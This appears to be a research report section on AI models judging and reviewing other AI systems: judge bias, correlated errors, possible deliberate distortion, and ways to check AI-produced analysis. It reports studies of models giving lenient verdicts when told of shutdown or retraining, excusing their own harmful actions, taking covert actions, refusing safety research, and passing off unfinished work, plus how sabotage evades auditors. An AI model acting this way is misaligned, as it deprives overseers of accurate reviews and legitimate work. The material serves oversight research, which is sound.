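Exclusion can also introduce unfairness, because different models then face different judges. Suppose a panel has a strict OpenAI judge that gives every answer a 6, and two other judges that give every answer an 8. A model from a developer with no judge on the panel averages 7.3. An equally good OpenAI model gets 8, because the exclusion rule removes the strict judge. Evaluators can avoid this by first correcting each judge's scores for its general strictness. When comparing two models, they can also drop both developers' judges,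 but on a panel of three this may leave only one.

Evaluators may also lose accuracy if they give a model less say in judging its own responses. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 70% of the weight in CAREBench's final scores, GPT-5.4 25% and Gemini 5%, because these weights agreed best with human labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the weighted panel's agreement with those labels was 0.55, compared with 0.50 when all three judges counted equally. Agreement between two parents who rated the same responses was 0.52. Claude therefore largely decided how safe its own responses were in the more accurate panel. When the researchers recalculated the results without Opus 4.6 as a judge, its responses still had a relatively low failure rate and GPT-5.4's a relatively high one. This supports the ranking better than the regression alone does.

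A mixed panel reduces the effect of self-preference but does not remove it. If one judge in eight raises its own answer by 1.22 places, the answer's average rank improves by only about 0.15. This does not help developers with no judge on the panel, such as those of Grok and Kimi in CAREBench, because every judge with an entry of its own pushes theirs down.

A developer's name is an imperfect guide to which models are related. Molmo-7B-D, one of the models that Koyama and colleagues tested, comes from a different organisation than Qwen but builds on a Qwen language model, so a rule based on company names would let it judge Qwen's outputs. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording how predictable each answer is to each judge, which could reveal such a connection even if the models' ancestry is unknown. However, neither this check nor a mixed panel protects against mistakes that unrelated models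 share.

### The developer's interests

A model could judge other models' writing fairly and still play down a finding that would embarrass its developer. The experiments on self-preference and family preference can't detect this, because they vary who wrote a text, not whose interests it affects. Ranking medical answers, for example, gives a model no reason to protect anyone's reputation. We therefore can't infer from the size of a model's self-preference how it would summarise an incident at its developer, or the evidence for a law its developer opposes.

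Developers set out how their models should behave in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. If such a document tells a model not to favour its developer, it shows what the company says it wants and gives outsiders a standard to test against. It isn't evidence that the model complies, because training can leave habits that nobody intended. A model that has learned to avoid favouring its developer could also overcorrect and judge it too harshly.

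Researchers could adapt the design that works for family preference by writing an account of a fictional incident, naming a different developer in each version, and having models from several developers rate how serious it was. For example, Claude might rate the incident 6.0 when it happens at Anthropic and 6.8 when it happens at OpenAI, while GPT rates the same versions 6.6 and 6.4. Claude's rating would then be 0.8 points lower for Anthropic than for OpenAI, and GPT's would be 0.2 points lower for OpenAI than for Anthropic, so the average bias towards their own developers would be 0.5 points. A company's general reputation would cancel out if it affected both models' ratings equally. The fictional setting is a weakness because a model may behave better when the incident looks like a test than it would in a real investigation.

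A bias towards AI companies in general would be harder to find, because all of the models might share it, and comparing them with one another would then not reveal it. Human experts could provide an outside standard, but on a question such as whether to license large training runs, they disagree and often have interests of their own.

Researchers could test a model for bias about AI regulation without having to agree on the right policy. They could write two memos of equal quality, one for a proposed AI law and one against it, plant ten comparable mistakes in each, and ask the model to find them. If it found nine in the memo for the law and six in the other, it would be checking the case for regulation more strictly. To make sure that the mistakes in one memo weren't just harder to find, they could swap the types of mistake between the memos and repeat the test. Running the test on a law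 about another industry, such as chemicals, would show whether the model is stricter with arguments for regulation in general or only for regulation of AI.

It isn't always clear which answer would serve the developer. When Claude rates how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads, a high figure could help sell the product and support the company's warnings about the pace of progress, while a low figure could reassure a regulator that the company is far from a danger threshold. Researchers who test for developer bias should therefore write down in advance which answer they think the developer would prefer. Otherwise they could read almost any result as favouritism.

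## Shared mistakes and deliberate distortion

Adding judges from rival developers reduces the effect of each model's preference for its own output, but the panel still misses any error that all its members miss. The value of a second AI reviewer therefore depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the misconduct in a set of transcripts, and a transcript passes only if neither reviewer flags it. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of what the first one missed, so 4% of the misconduct gets past both. If their misses are correlated, the share is larger:

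missed by both = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Here p is each reviewer's miss rate, and r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same cases. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.6, both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%, of cases. Out of 100 cases, the first reviewer misses 20. An independent second reviewer would find 16 of those, but a second reviewer with this correlation finds only about six.

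Correlation also makes a second reviewer worse at removing false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, the first reviewer raised 4,950 false alarms, and a second reviewer that made its mistakes independently would have cut them to about 250. If the two reviewers' mistakes were correlated at r = 0.6, about 3,070 would remain. Only 19% of the transcripts that both reviewers flagged would be real cases, compared with 72% if their mistakes were independent.

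An evaluator with labelled transcripts can calculate r by counting the cases that both reviewers miss. Even a small set helps. On METR's 103 examples of reward hacking, two reviewers with 80% recall each would both miss about four if their misses were independent, and about 14 if r were 0.6.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Raw agreement between two models says little about this, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their verdicts match 82% of the time by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract this chance agreement:

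similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two reviewers who give yes-or-no verdicts and have the same error rate, this measure equals r. The two reviewers in the example agree on 87.2% of cases and would agree on 68% by chance, so their similarity is (0.872 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.6. On multiple-choice questions, the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

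Goel and colleagues sorted 130 openly available models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

Judge models also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. This bias also appeared between unrelated models, so excluding judges from the same developer as the model being judged doesn't eliminate it.

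Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a different measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was about two percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about five points higher with an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both erred, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

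*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

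A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, but a test in which judges chose the better of two responses gave a similar result. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated votes from the same judge also add little when its errors are correlated.

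*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three developers, and each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, so together they count as about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different developers hardly helped. Across six frontier models, the correlation averaged 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

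On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the three judges averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. The Gemini models were hardly more correlated on this dataset than much weaker open models, which suggests that correlation does not rise with capability on every task.

Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of the apparent rise. If a response has the wrong label, two judges that assess it correctly will both disagree with the label, and the researchers will count this as a shared error. If 3% of the labels are wrong and two judges each make real errors on 5% of items, independently of each other, the measured correlation between their errors would be about 0.33 instead of 0. Hossain and colleagues found that changing labels at random made little difference, but they tested this on ten weaker judges with an average accuracy of about 63%.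 A few wrong labels account for a small share of the measured errors of judges that weak, but could account for a large share among judges with 92% accuracy.

Researchers also disagree about whether it helps to choose a model from another family. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products in online shops, found that errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, perhaps because their frontier models were all similarly capable. The table shows what the various correlations would mean for two reviewers that each miss 20% of cases.

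| Judges compared | Correlation of errors | Cases both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 4.0% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| Average of nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10.2% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 13.0% |

The correlation between frontier models and small open ones was much lower, at 0.07. A weaker second reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If the first reviewer misses 20% of cases and a small open model misses 34%, with a correlation of 0.07, about 8% get past both, compared with 13% for two strong reviewers with a correlation of 0.56. However, the weaker model will probably raise more false alarms, which somebody has to deal with.

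The judges in these studies answered exam questions, compared short texts or labelled products. None read long transcripts of agents at work, so the value of r for finding misconduct is still unknown. Shared weaknesses seem likely in that task too. In Hall and Thompson's experiment, the cases that reviewers missed were the trickier ones. If what makes a case hard for one model also makes it hard for others, a second model will help least with the cases the first is most likely to miss.

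### What deliberate distortion would require

Researchers can estimate an honest reviewer's error rate from labelled examples because its mistakes don't depend on what is at stake. But a reviewer that distorts its findings on purpose could do well on every one of those examples and still mislead people about the one incident that matters.

OpenAI uses the term "covert actions" for the "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". Together with Apollo Research, it found such actions in models from several developers, including its own o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, in environments built to test for them. For an analysing model to do the same in a real review, four conditions would have to hold:

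1. It has a motive, such as protecting the model it is analysing.
2. It recognises that the task is an occasion to act on the motive, and is not a test.
3. It is able to mislead the people who will read its analysis.
4. Its chance of being caught is low.

A model that weighs the consequences would act only if the fourth condition were met. That condition also determines whether anyone else would ever find out. The evidence for each condition comes from separate experiments, mostly with different models, and none shows a model meeting all four while reviewing real records.

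### Motive

The most worrying motive would be a wish to protect other models. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang calls it "peer-preservation" when models shield other models from shutdown, such as by inflating their scores. The paper offers a way of organising such findings, so an overseer can't learn from it how often an analysing model would do this.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on a closely related question in *Context Over Content*. They collected 1,520 responses, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful, and had three judge models mark each one as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw every response four times, once with instructions that didn't mention consequences and three times with a different sentence added. The added sentences said that low scores would get the judged model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently shut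 down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users. Since the responses stayed the same, any consistent change in the verdicts must come from the added sentence.

The judges became more lenient, especially towards subtly harmful responses. On one set of these, the warning about retraining lowered the share marked as unsafe by six to seven percentage points. The largest change came from a version of DeepSeek-R1, which marked 33.1% as unsafe without the extra sentence and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release.

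On these responses, the threat of permanent shutdown had a weaker effect than the threat of retraining for all three judges, and for DeepSeek-R1 it lowered the share by only 2.3 points. It should have had the strongest effect if the judges had been trying to save other models. The prospect of release to millions of users made the judges more lenient, though it should have made a careful judge stricter. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the judges have learned to avoid conflict, which fits the results better than loyalty does. Either way, an overseer would get verdicts that are too mild.

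The effect is also less certain than the paper's headline suggests. A change of 9.8 points is about 15 responses out of 150. The researchers report that 58 of their 72 comparisons showed leniency, but they include comparisons in which nothing changed. All three judges are open models well behind the current frontier. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so someone reading it would have had no warning that the consequences had influenced the verdict.

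A model might also distort its analysis to protect itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions such as a code change or an email. A model rated the action either in a new conversation, where a user supplied it, or in a follow-up to the conversation in which the model had taken it. Unlike in tests of self-preference, the text stayed the same and only its place in the conversation changed.

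Models judged an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier work. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the material. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them. In a test of whether code worked, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.92 when the model rated its own code one turn later, and to 0.89 when it rated the code in the same answer. More reasoning did not reliably reduce this leniency.

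Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, which counts against deliberate self-protection, since a model that wanted to protect itself would presumably have used that information. Khullar and colleagues think the effect is unlikely to have the same causes as deliberate collusion between models. Mythos 5 was likewise better at judging its own evidence in a fresh conversation.

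This is mostly good news for AI-produced analysis, because a reviewer that receives a transcript in a new conversation avoids most of the bias, even if it is the same model. But an agent that reports on its own work at the end of a long task is still subject to it. Tests of monitors can understate the bias because researchers usually use a fixed set of examples written by other models or people, where the bias is much weaker.

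### Underperformance on safety research

A model might have a reason to do safety research badly if the research could restrict it or change its values. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would do this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. The tasks involved monitoring, changing or improving the behaviour of an AI model, which in some versions was the assistant itself. Each task gave the assistant opportunities to do poor work on purpose.

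The researchers confirmed no sabotage in any of the four. An AI grader had flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. If the institute had published the flags without checking them, it would have accused models of sabotage that nobody could confirm.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. They objected most to its purpose, for instance when it would reduce models' autonomy. These refusals show that the purpose of research can affect whether a model will do it, which is part of what a motive requires. But the models refused openly, so an overseer can give the work to another model or a person.

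One objection to these experiments is that the situations were contrived. Souly and colleagues used another AI model to play the user and the computer system, and instructed it to look for misalignment. It sometimes turned a harmless task, such as improving a model's mathematics, into one that the tested model found objectionable, so the test itself produced some of the refusals. Gupta and colleagues told their judges explicitly what would happen to the judged model. Few real evaluators would do this, although a capable reviewer could often guess the consequences.

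A model may also behave better in a scenario it identifies as a likely test than it would in real use, so finding no sabotage in a contrived scenario is less reassuring.

### Recognising the occasion and avoiding detection

Souly and colleagues measured how often models wrote that they might be in a test. The early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and in 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The models could have suspected a test more often than they wrote.

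The researchers also asked models to tell simulated work from real work. On ordinary coding tasks, the models did little better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. They did better when the simulation contained an opportunity for sabotage. A model might therefore mistake a real opportunity for a test and behave well, or at least be unsure whether it was one.

An analysing model in a real investigation can more easily meet the other half of this condition, because its instructions usually specify whose behaviour it is examining and why. GPT-5.6 Sol could identify the agents as OpenAI's from the transcripts, but it could not determine whether somebody would check a given passage.

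There is good evidence that analysing models can mislead their readers, because they have done so by accident. The Hugging Face investigators took some time to notice that their agents' work had missing data and invented differences. The same errors made on purpose would have been no easier to catch. In Anthropic's simulations, models have also mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next.

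For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert sabotage AI safety experiments. Human auditors told the sabotaged experiments from the honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the best AI auditors reached about 0.73 to 0.74. The saboteur was a person who already knew the honest results, so the experiment measures how hard such sabotage is to detect, not whether models would attempt it.

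The evidence is therefore strongest for two of the four conditions, the ability to mislead and a low chance of being caught. It is mixed for recognition and weakest for motive. The leniency that researchers have measured doesn't look like loyalty or self-protection, and in the one test of safety research, models refused openly instead of sabotaging the work. But a model can have a more ordinary motive, such as making unfinished work look finished, which METR has documented in other agents.

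### The case that the known failures are honest errors

In the documented uses of AI to analyse AI, nobody has reported catching a model deliberately falsifying its analysis. METR's investigators noticed no such falsification but could not rule it out. The failures people have found all have simpler explanations, such as an incomplete search or an overly trusting reviewer.

The direction of the errors also fits this explanation. A review distorted to protect the analysed model should contain errors in that model's favour. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were in the model's favour, such as the mild account of the malicious code. But any exaggeration of the agents' abilities would hardly have helped them, and the invented differences didn't obviously help anyone.

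This argument is limited because the pattern of a model's errors can't prove whether the model is honest. The experiments by Gupta and Khullar show that errors can consistently favour one side without any sign of intent, and a model whose errors are mixed could still be making a few deliberate ones among many innocent ones. Still, honest error better explains what people have observed so far, because it accounts for every known case and requires nothing that the labelled tests haven't already shown.

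### What it means that nobody has found distortion

Finding no deliberate distortion in AI-produced analysis is stronger evidence when the checks are more likely to catch it. Suppose people check 300 AI-produced analyses and find no deliberate distortion. If their checks would catch every case, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such analyses are distorted. If the checks would catch only 30% of cases, that limit rises to about 3.3%.

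Adding a second AI checker lowers that limit less if the two checkers tend to miss the same cases. Two independent checkers that each catch 30% of cases would together catch 51%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, they catch only 38%, and the limit falls from 3.3% to about 2.6%. This also assumes that neither checker would cover for the other.

The calculation treats all 300 analyses as equally likely to be distorted. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught, or when something else triggered it. If one of the 300 analyses will decide whether a company releases a model, finding no distortion in the 299 routine ones is weak evidence that this one is sound.

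Tests before release can also miss some kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that none of OpenAI's existing tests had captured, and the company paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. Those failures were not distorted analyses, but they show that a clean test record can depend as much on what the tests cover as on how the model behaves.

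The clean record so far is reasonable evidence that current models don't routinely falsify their analyses, because even poor detection would probably have caught frequent falsification. It is much weaker evidence about rare distortions in high-stakes cases, or about later models.

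## How AI-produced analysis can be checked

Suppose an AI reviewer reads 100,000 transcripts of a developer's agents at work, and the developer announces that there was no serious incident. The announcement could be wrong because transcripts were missing or altered, because the reviewer overlooked an incident or explained it away, or because the reviewer didn't read everything it claimed to have read. No single check catches all of these failures, and the checks differ greatly in cost.

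### Securing the records

Records can be protected against later changes with little added time or data. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who edits an old entry has to recompute every later hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites a finding that a tamper-evident log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log design meant to add less than a millisecond per event. An outside party should hold a copy of the latest hash, because otherwise the operator could rebuild the whole chain undetected. For this reason, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log under the operator's sole control still requires trust in the operator.

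A hash chain can't show whether a log was true or complete when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and usually writes its log. They added a hash chain to the log and made the harness falsify the entries. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's check.

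Records can also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

Careful reading often misses such problems. Dai and colleagues altered copies of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people which records looked altered. The best model recognised 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, recognised 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

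A second record, which the harness could not write to, worked much better. The researchers logged everything that passed between harness and model, then compared the two records in both directions. On one set of runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The main drawback is that somebody has to set up the second record before anything goes wrong. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

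A second record could show whether the 100,000 transcripts in the developer's announcement are the full number. Checking the total this way might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's first search for security incidents. The company that provides the model could keep the second record, but that company is the developer itself when the developer's agents run on its own model. A reviewer could also misread a perfect record.

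### Tying each claim to its evidence

Nobody can check a claim of "no serious incident" until someone defines a serious incident. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim about an agent must specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided.

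Zhao invents the example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. If the approval log is complete and one of these emails has no approval, the claim is false. To support the claim, the firm must show that every such email was recorded and approved. If an hour of the approval log is lost, the log can't show whether emails sent in that hour were approved.

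Likewise, one confirmed incident would refute the developer's announcement, but no passage in any transcript can prove it. The AI reviewer can, however, give a verdict on every transcript and, for each suspicious case it dismissed, cite the passage it relied on.

A simple program can check whether those passages exist, using very little computation. When Dai and colleagues asked three models about agents' runs and had them quote their evidence, 4%, 7% and 15% of the quotations did not appear in the material. The program can also record who wrote each passage. An agent's statement that it had permission is weaker evidence than a permission record from another system. The models were poor at making this distinction, and overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. A reviewer that makes this mistake will tend to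 accept an agent's excuses, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Hugging Face investigation.

To check a number, others must be able to rerun the computation that produced it. Zhao provided such a computation for a test of rules that flag AI agents with more permissions than their task requires. The test covers 1,187 agent configurations, takes about a second and gave identical output when rerun. Rerunning a computation confirms the arithmetic but does not show that the result means much. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, but its scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and a rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601.

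Tracing claims to evidence catches invented quotations and wrong totals, but not anything the reviewer left out. It also can't show that a genuine quotation supports the conclusion drawn from it, as Anthropic found with its first explanation of its security incidents.

### Re-reading a random sample

People can look for what the reviewer left out by re-reading some of the transcripts themselves. If they check a random sample of 300 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the reviewer's error rate is below about 1%. With an error rate of 1%, a sample that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

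That is useful evidence of the reviewer's general reliability, but 1% of 100,000 transcripts is still 1,000. The table shows how likely a random sample is to include at least one transcript with a serious incident, and how long the sample takes to read at half an hour per transcript.

| Transcripts with a serious incident | Sample of 300 (150 hours) | Sample of 3,000 (1,500 hours) |
|---|---|---|
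| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 100 | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |

People can learn more from the same hours of checking by sampling the transcripts where an incident is most likely. If only 2,000 of the transcripts show any internet access, and people check 300 of those at random and find no errors, they can estimate that the reviewer made at most about 20 errors in that group, but they can't conclude anything about the other 98,000.

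The calculation works because chance decides which transcripts people read. If the analysing model misreads 2% of the transcripts, a random sample of 300 would include no misread ones only about once in 400 tries. If the model chooses the 300, the sample could include none every time, even if the model isn't trying to mislead anyone, because it may offer the cases it finds clearest. A sample chosen by the developer has the same defect. Someone else should draw the sample, and only after the model has submitted all its verdicts, so that it can't read those transcripts more carefully than the rest.

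The limit is higher if the human readers overlook errors, as the auditors of sabotaged safety experiments often did.

### Planting known cases

When real incidents are too rare to turn up in a sample, a tester can hide invented ones among the transcripts and count how many the AI reviewer reports. If the reviewer reports 57 of 60, its measured recall is 95%, with a range of roughly 86% to 99% due to sampling error.

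How much a clean result supports the developer's claim depends on how likely an incident seemed beforehand. If an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a single serious incident occurred, a clean result lowers this to about 1.2% if the reviewer has 95% recall, or about 3.4% if it has 86% recall. These figures apply only to incidents that resemble the planted ones. If the reviewer would catch an unfamiliar kind of incident only half the time, a clean result lowers the chance that one occurred only from 20% to 11%.

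Planted cases also show when a reviewer has skipped much of the material. A reviewer that read only half of the transcripts would find about half as many planted cases as one that read them all, even if it claimed to have read everything.

The main difficulty is making the planted cases realistic, because a reviewer might recognise a crude one as a test. Dai and colleagues used their altered records only after a strong model, shown an altered copy next to the original, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. They had to repair their alteration program five times to meet this requirement. Planting an entire incident is harder than changing one entry, because the later steps of the transcript have to fit the invented event. A reviewer that can still tell planted cases from real ones could report every planted case and conceal a real one.

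### Repeating the analysis

Running the analysis again with different prompts, or with another developer's model, can show that a result depended on the wording of a prompt or the tendencies of one model. This check takes mostly computing time.

If the second model flags 400 transcripts that the first one cleared, at least one of the models is wrong about each of them. People could read all 400 in 200 hours, at half an hour per transcript, and one confirmed incident would refute the developer's claim. Agreement between the models is less informative, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

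Published test results suggest that disagreement is common but that few people check for it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 results on 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 51.9% of the cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Different settings could explain many of these differences, but readers often can't tell, because 96.5% of the measurements were reported without at least one setting needed to reproduce them.

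Repeating an analysis can also mislead readers if a developer tries ten prompts and publishes only the most flattering result. Fixing the prompts in advance and reporting every run prevents this. Dai and colleagues registered 59 predictions before their later experiments. They report that 45 held as written, and they identify the ones that did not. They also dropped most of their findings about agent frameworks, which relied on an AI model's verdicts, because people agreed with too few of those verdicts. They had required 80% agreement in a sample, and people agreed with 26 of 33, one too few.

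### Having models argue

Another option is to have one model attack a finding and another defend it, with a person as judge. This suits the claim that no serious incident occurred, because the attacking model needs to find only one incident to disprove it. That model could present the ten worst transcripts, the defending model could argue that each was harmless, and the judge could read the passages that both cite.

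*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether arguments from AI models help people judge claims outside their expertise. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, each participant questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

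Debate therefore improved people's answers, but they were still wrong about four times in ten. The evidence that debate works better than a single advocate is weaker than these changes suggest, because the two groups started at different levels and finished nine points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of fewer than 100 people.

Among human judges, combining several people's verdicts after a debate, weighted by their confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, so an overseer should collect separate verdicts. Replacing the human judges with AI is riskier. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

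A debate can expose a weak reason for dismissing a suspicious transcript. It won't reveal an incident that the challenger also overlooks, so a tester should plant cases to test the challenger too.

### Whether people notice the errors

Most of these checks eventually depend on a person deciding whether AI-written work is right. Experiments show that people often accept work that is wrong.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation of the answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

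| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 26% |
| Relevant paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 60% |

The explanations made people faster but much worse at catching errors. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because people with explanations also rejected fewer correct answers, which made up for many of the wrong ones they accepted. A developer could therefore report that explanations save time without significantly reducing accuracy, even though people who used them missed more than half of the errors. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and the AI had instructions to justify each answer, so experts with a more neutral assistant might do better.

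Even experts can be misled by wrong AI output. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and others, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

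People learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI model. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants showed no sign of learning which model to trust.

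Someone who reviews AI-written incident reports normally gets no feedback, because nobody knows the right answer. A supervisor could provide some by adding a few false findings to the reports, checking whether the reviewer catches them, and then revealing which findings were false. This would measure the share of errors the reviewer catches and might increase it, although Jones and colleagues tested short reasoning questions, not long reports.

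*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they must decide before seeing it. In the check of 300 transcripts, readers should therefore record their own verdicts before they see the AI reviewer's. Prompts to think harder are less dependable. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Those prompted to examine assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those given "what if" prompts missed the most.

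The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took more work. Reviewers would therefore be more likely to approve a finding if the interface let them approve it with one click but required a written reason for rejecting it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that some participants even checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

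### When checking is easier than producing

Proposals to rely on AI-produced analysis often assume that checking work is easier than doing it. This is clearly true of formal proofs, where a computer can verify each step regardless of how the proof was found. A count that comes with a list, such as the count of the 56 sandbox escapes, is also easier to check than to produce. The claim that there were no others is not, because confirming it takes another search.

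Answers that combine information from several places are also hard to check. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given the full article were more accurate on lists and summaries than people given AI explanations. The kind of help made no clear difference on simple facts, such as where a study took place. An incident report consists largely of such summaries, and its source material can be millions of times longer than the sentence a reader wants to check.

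Severity may have no single right answer to check against, but one can still measure how far experts agree with one another and use that as the standard for the AI. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, do this at Forum AI, a company that builds AI judges. They interview experts, turn their reasoning into written standards, and have other experts apply the standards to a set of examples. They then adjust the AI judge to match the experts, keeping the standards fixed so that they can't redefine a good answer to suit the judge.

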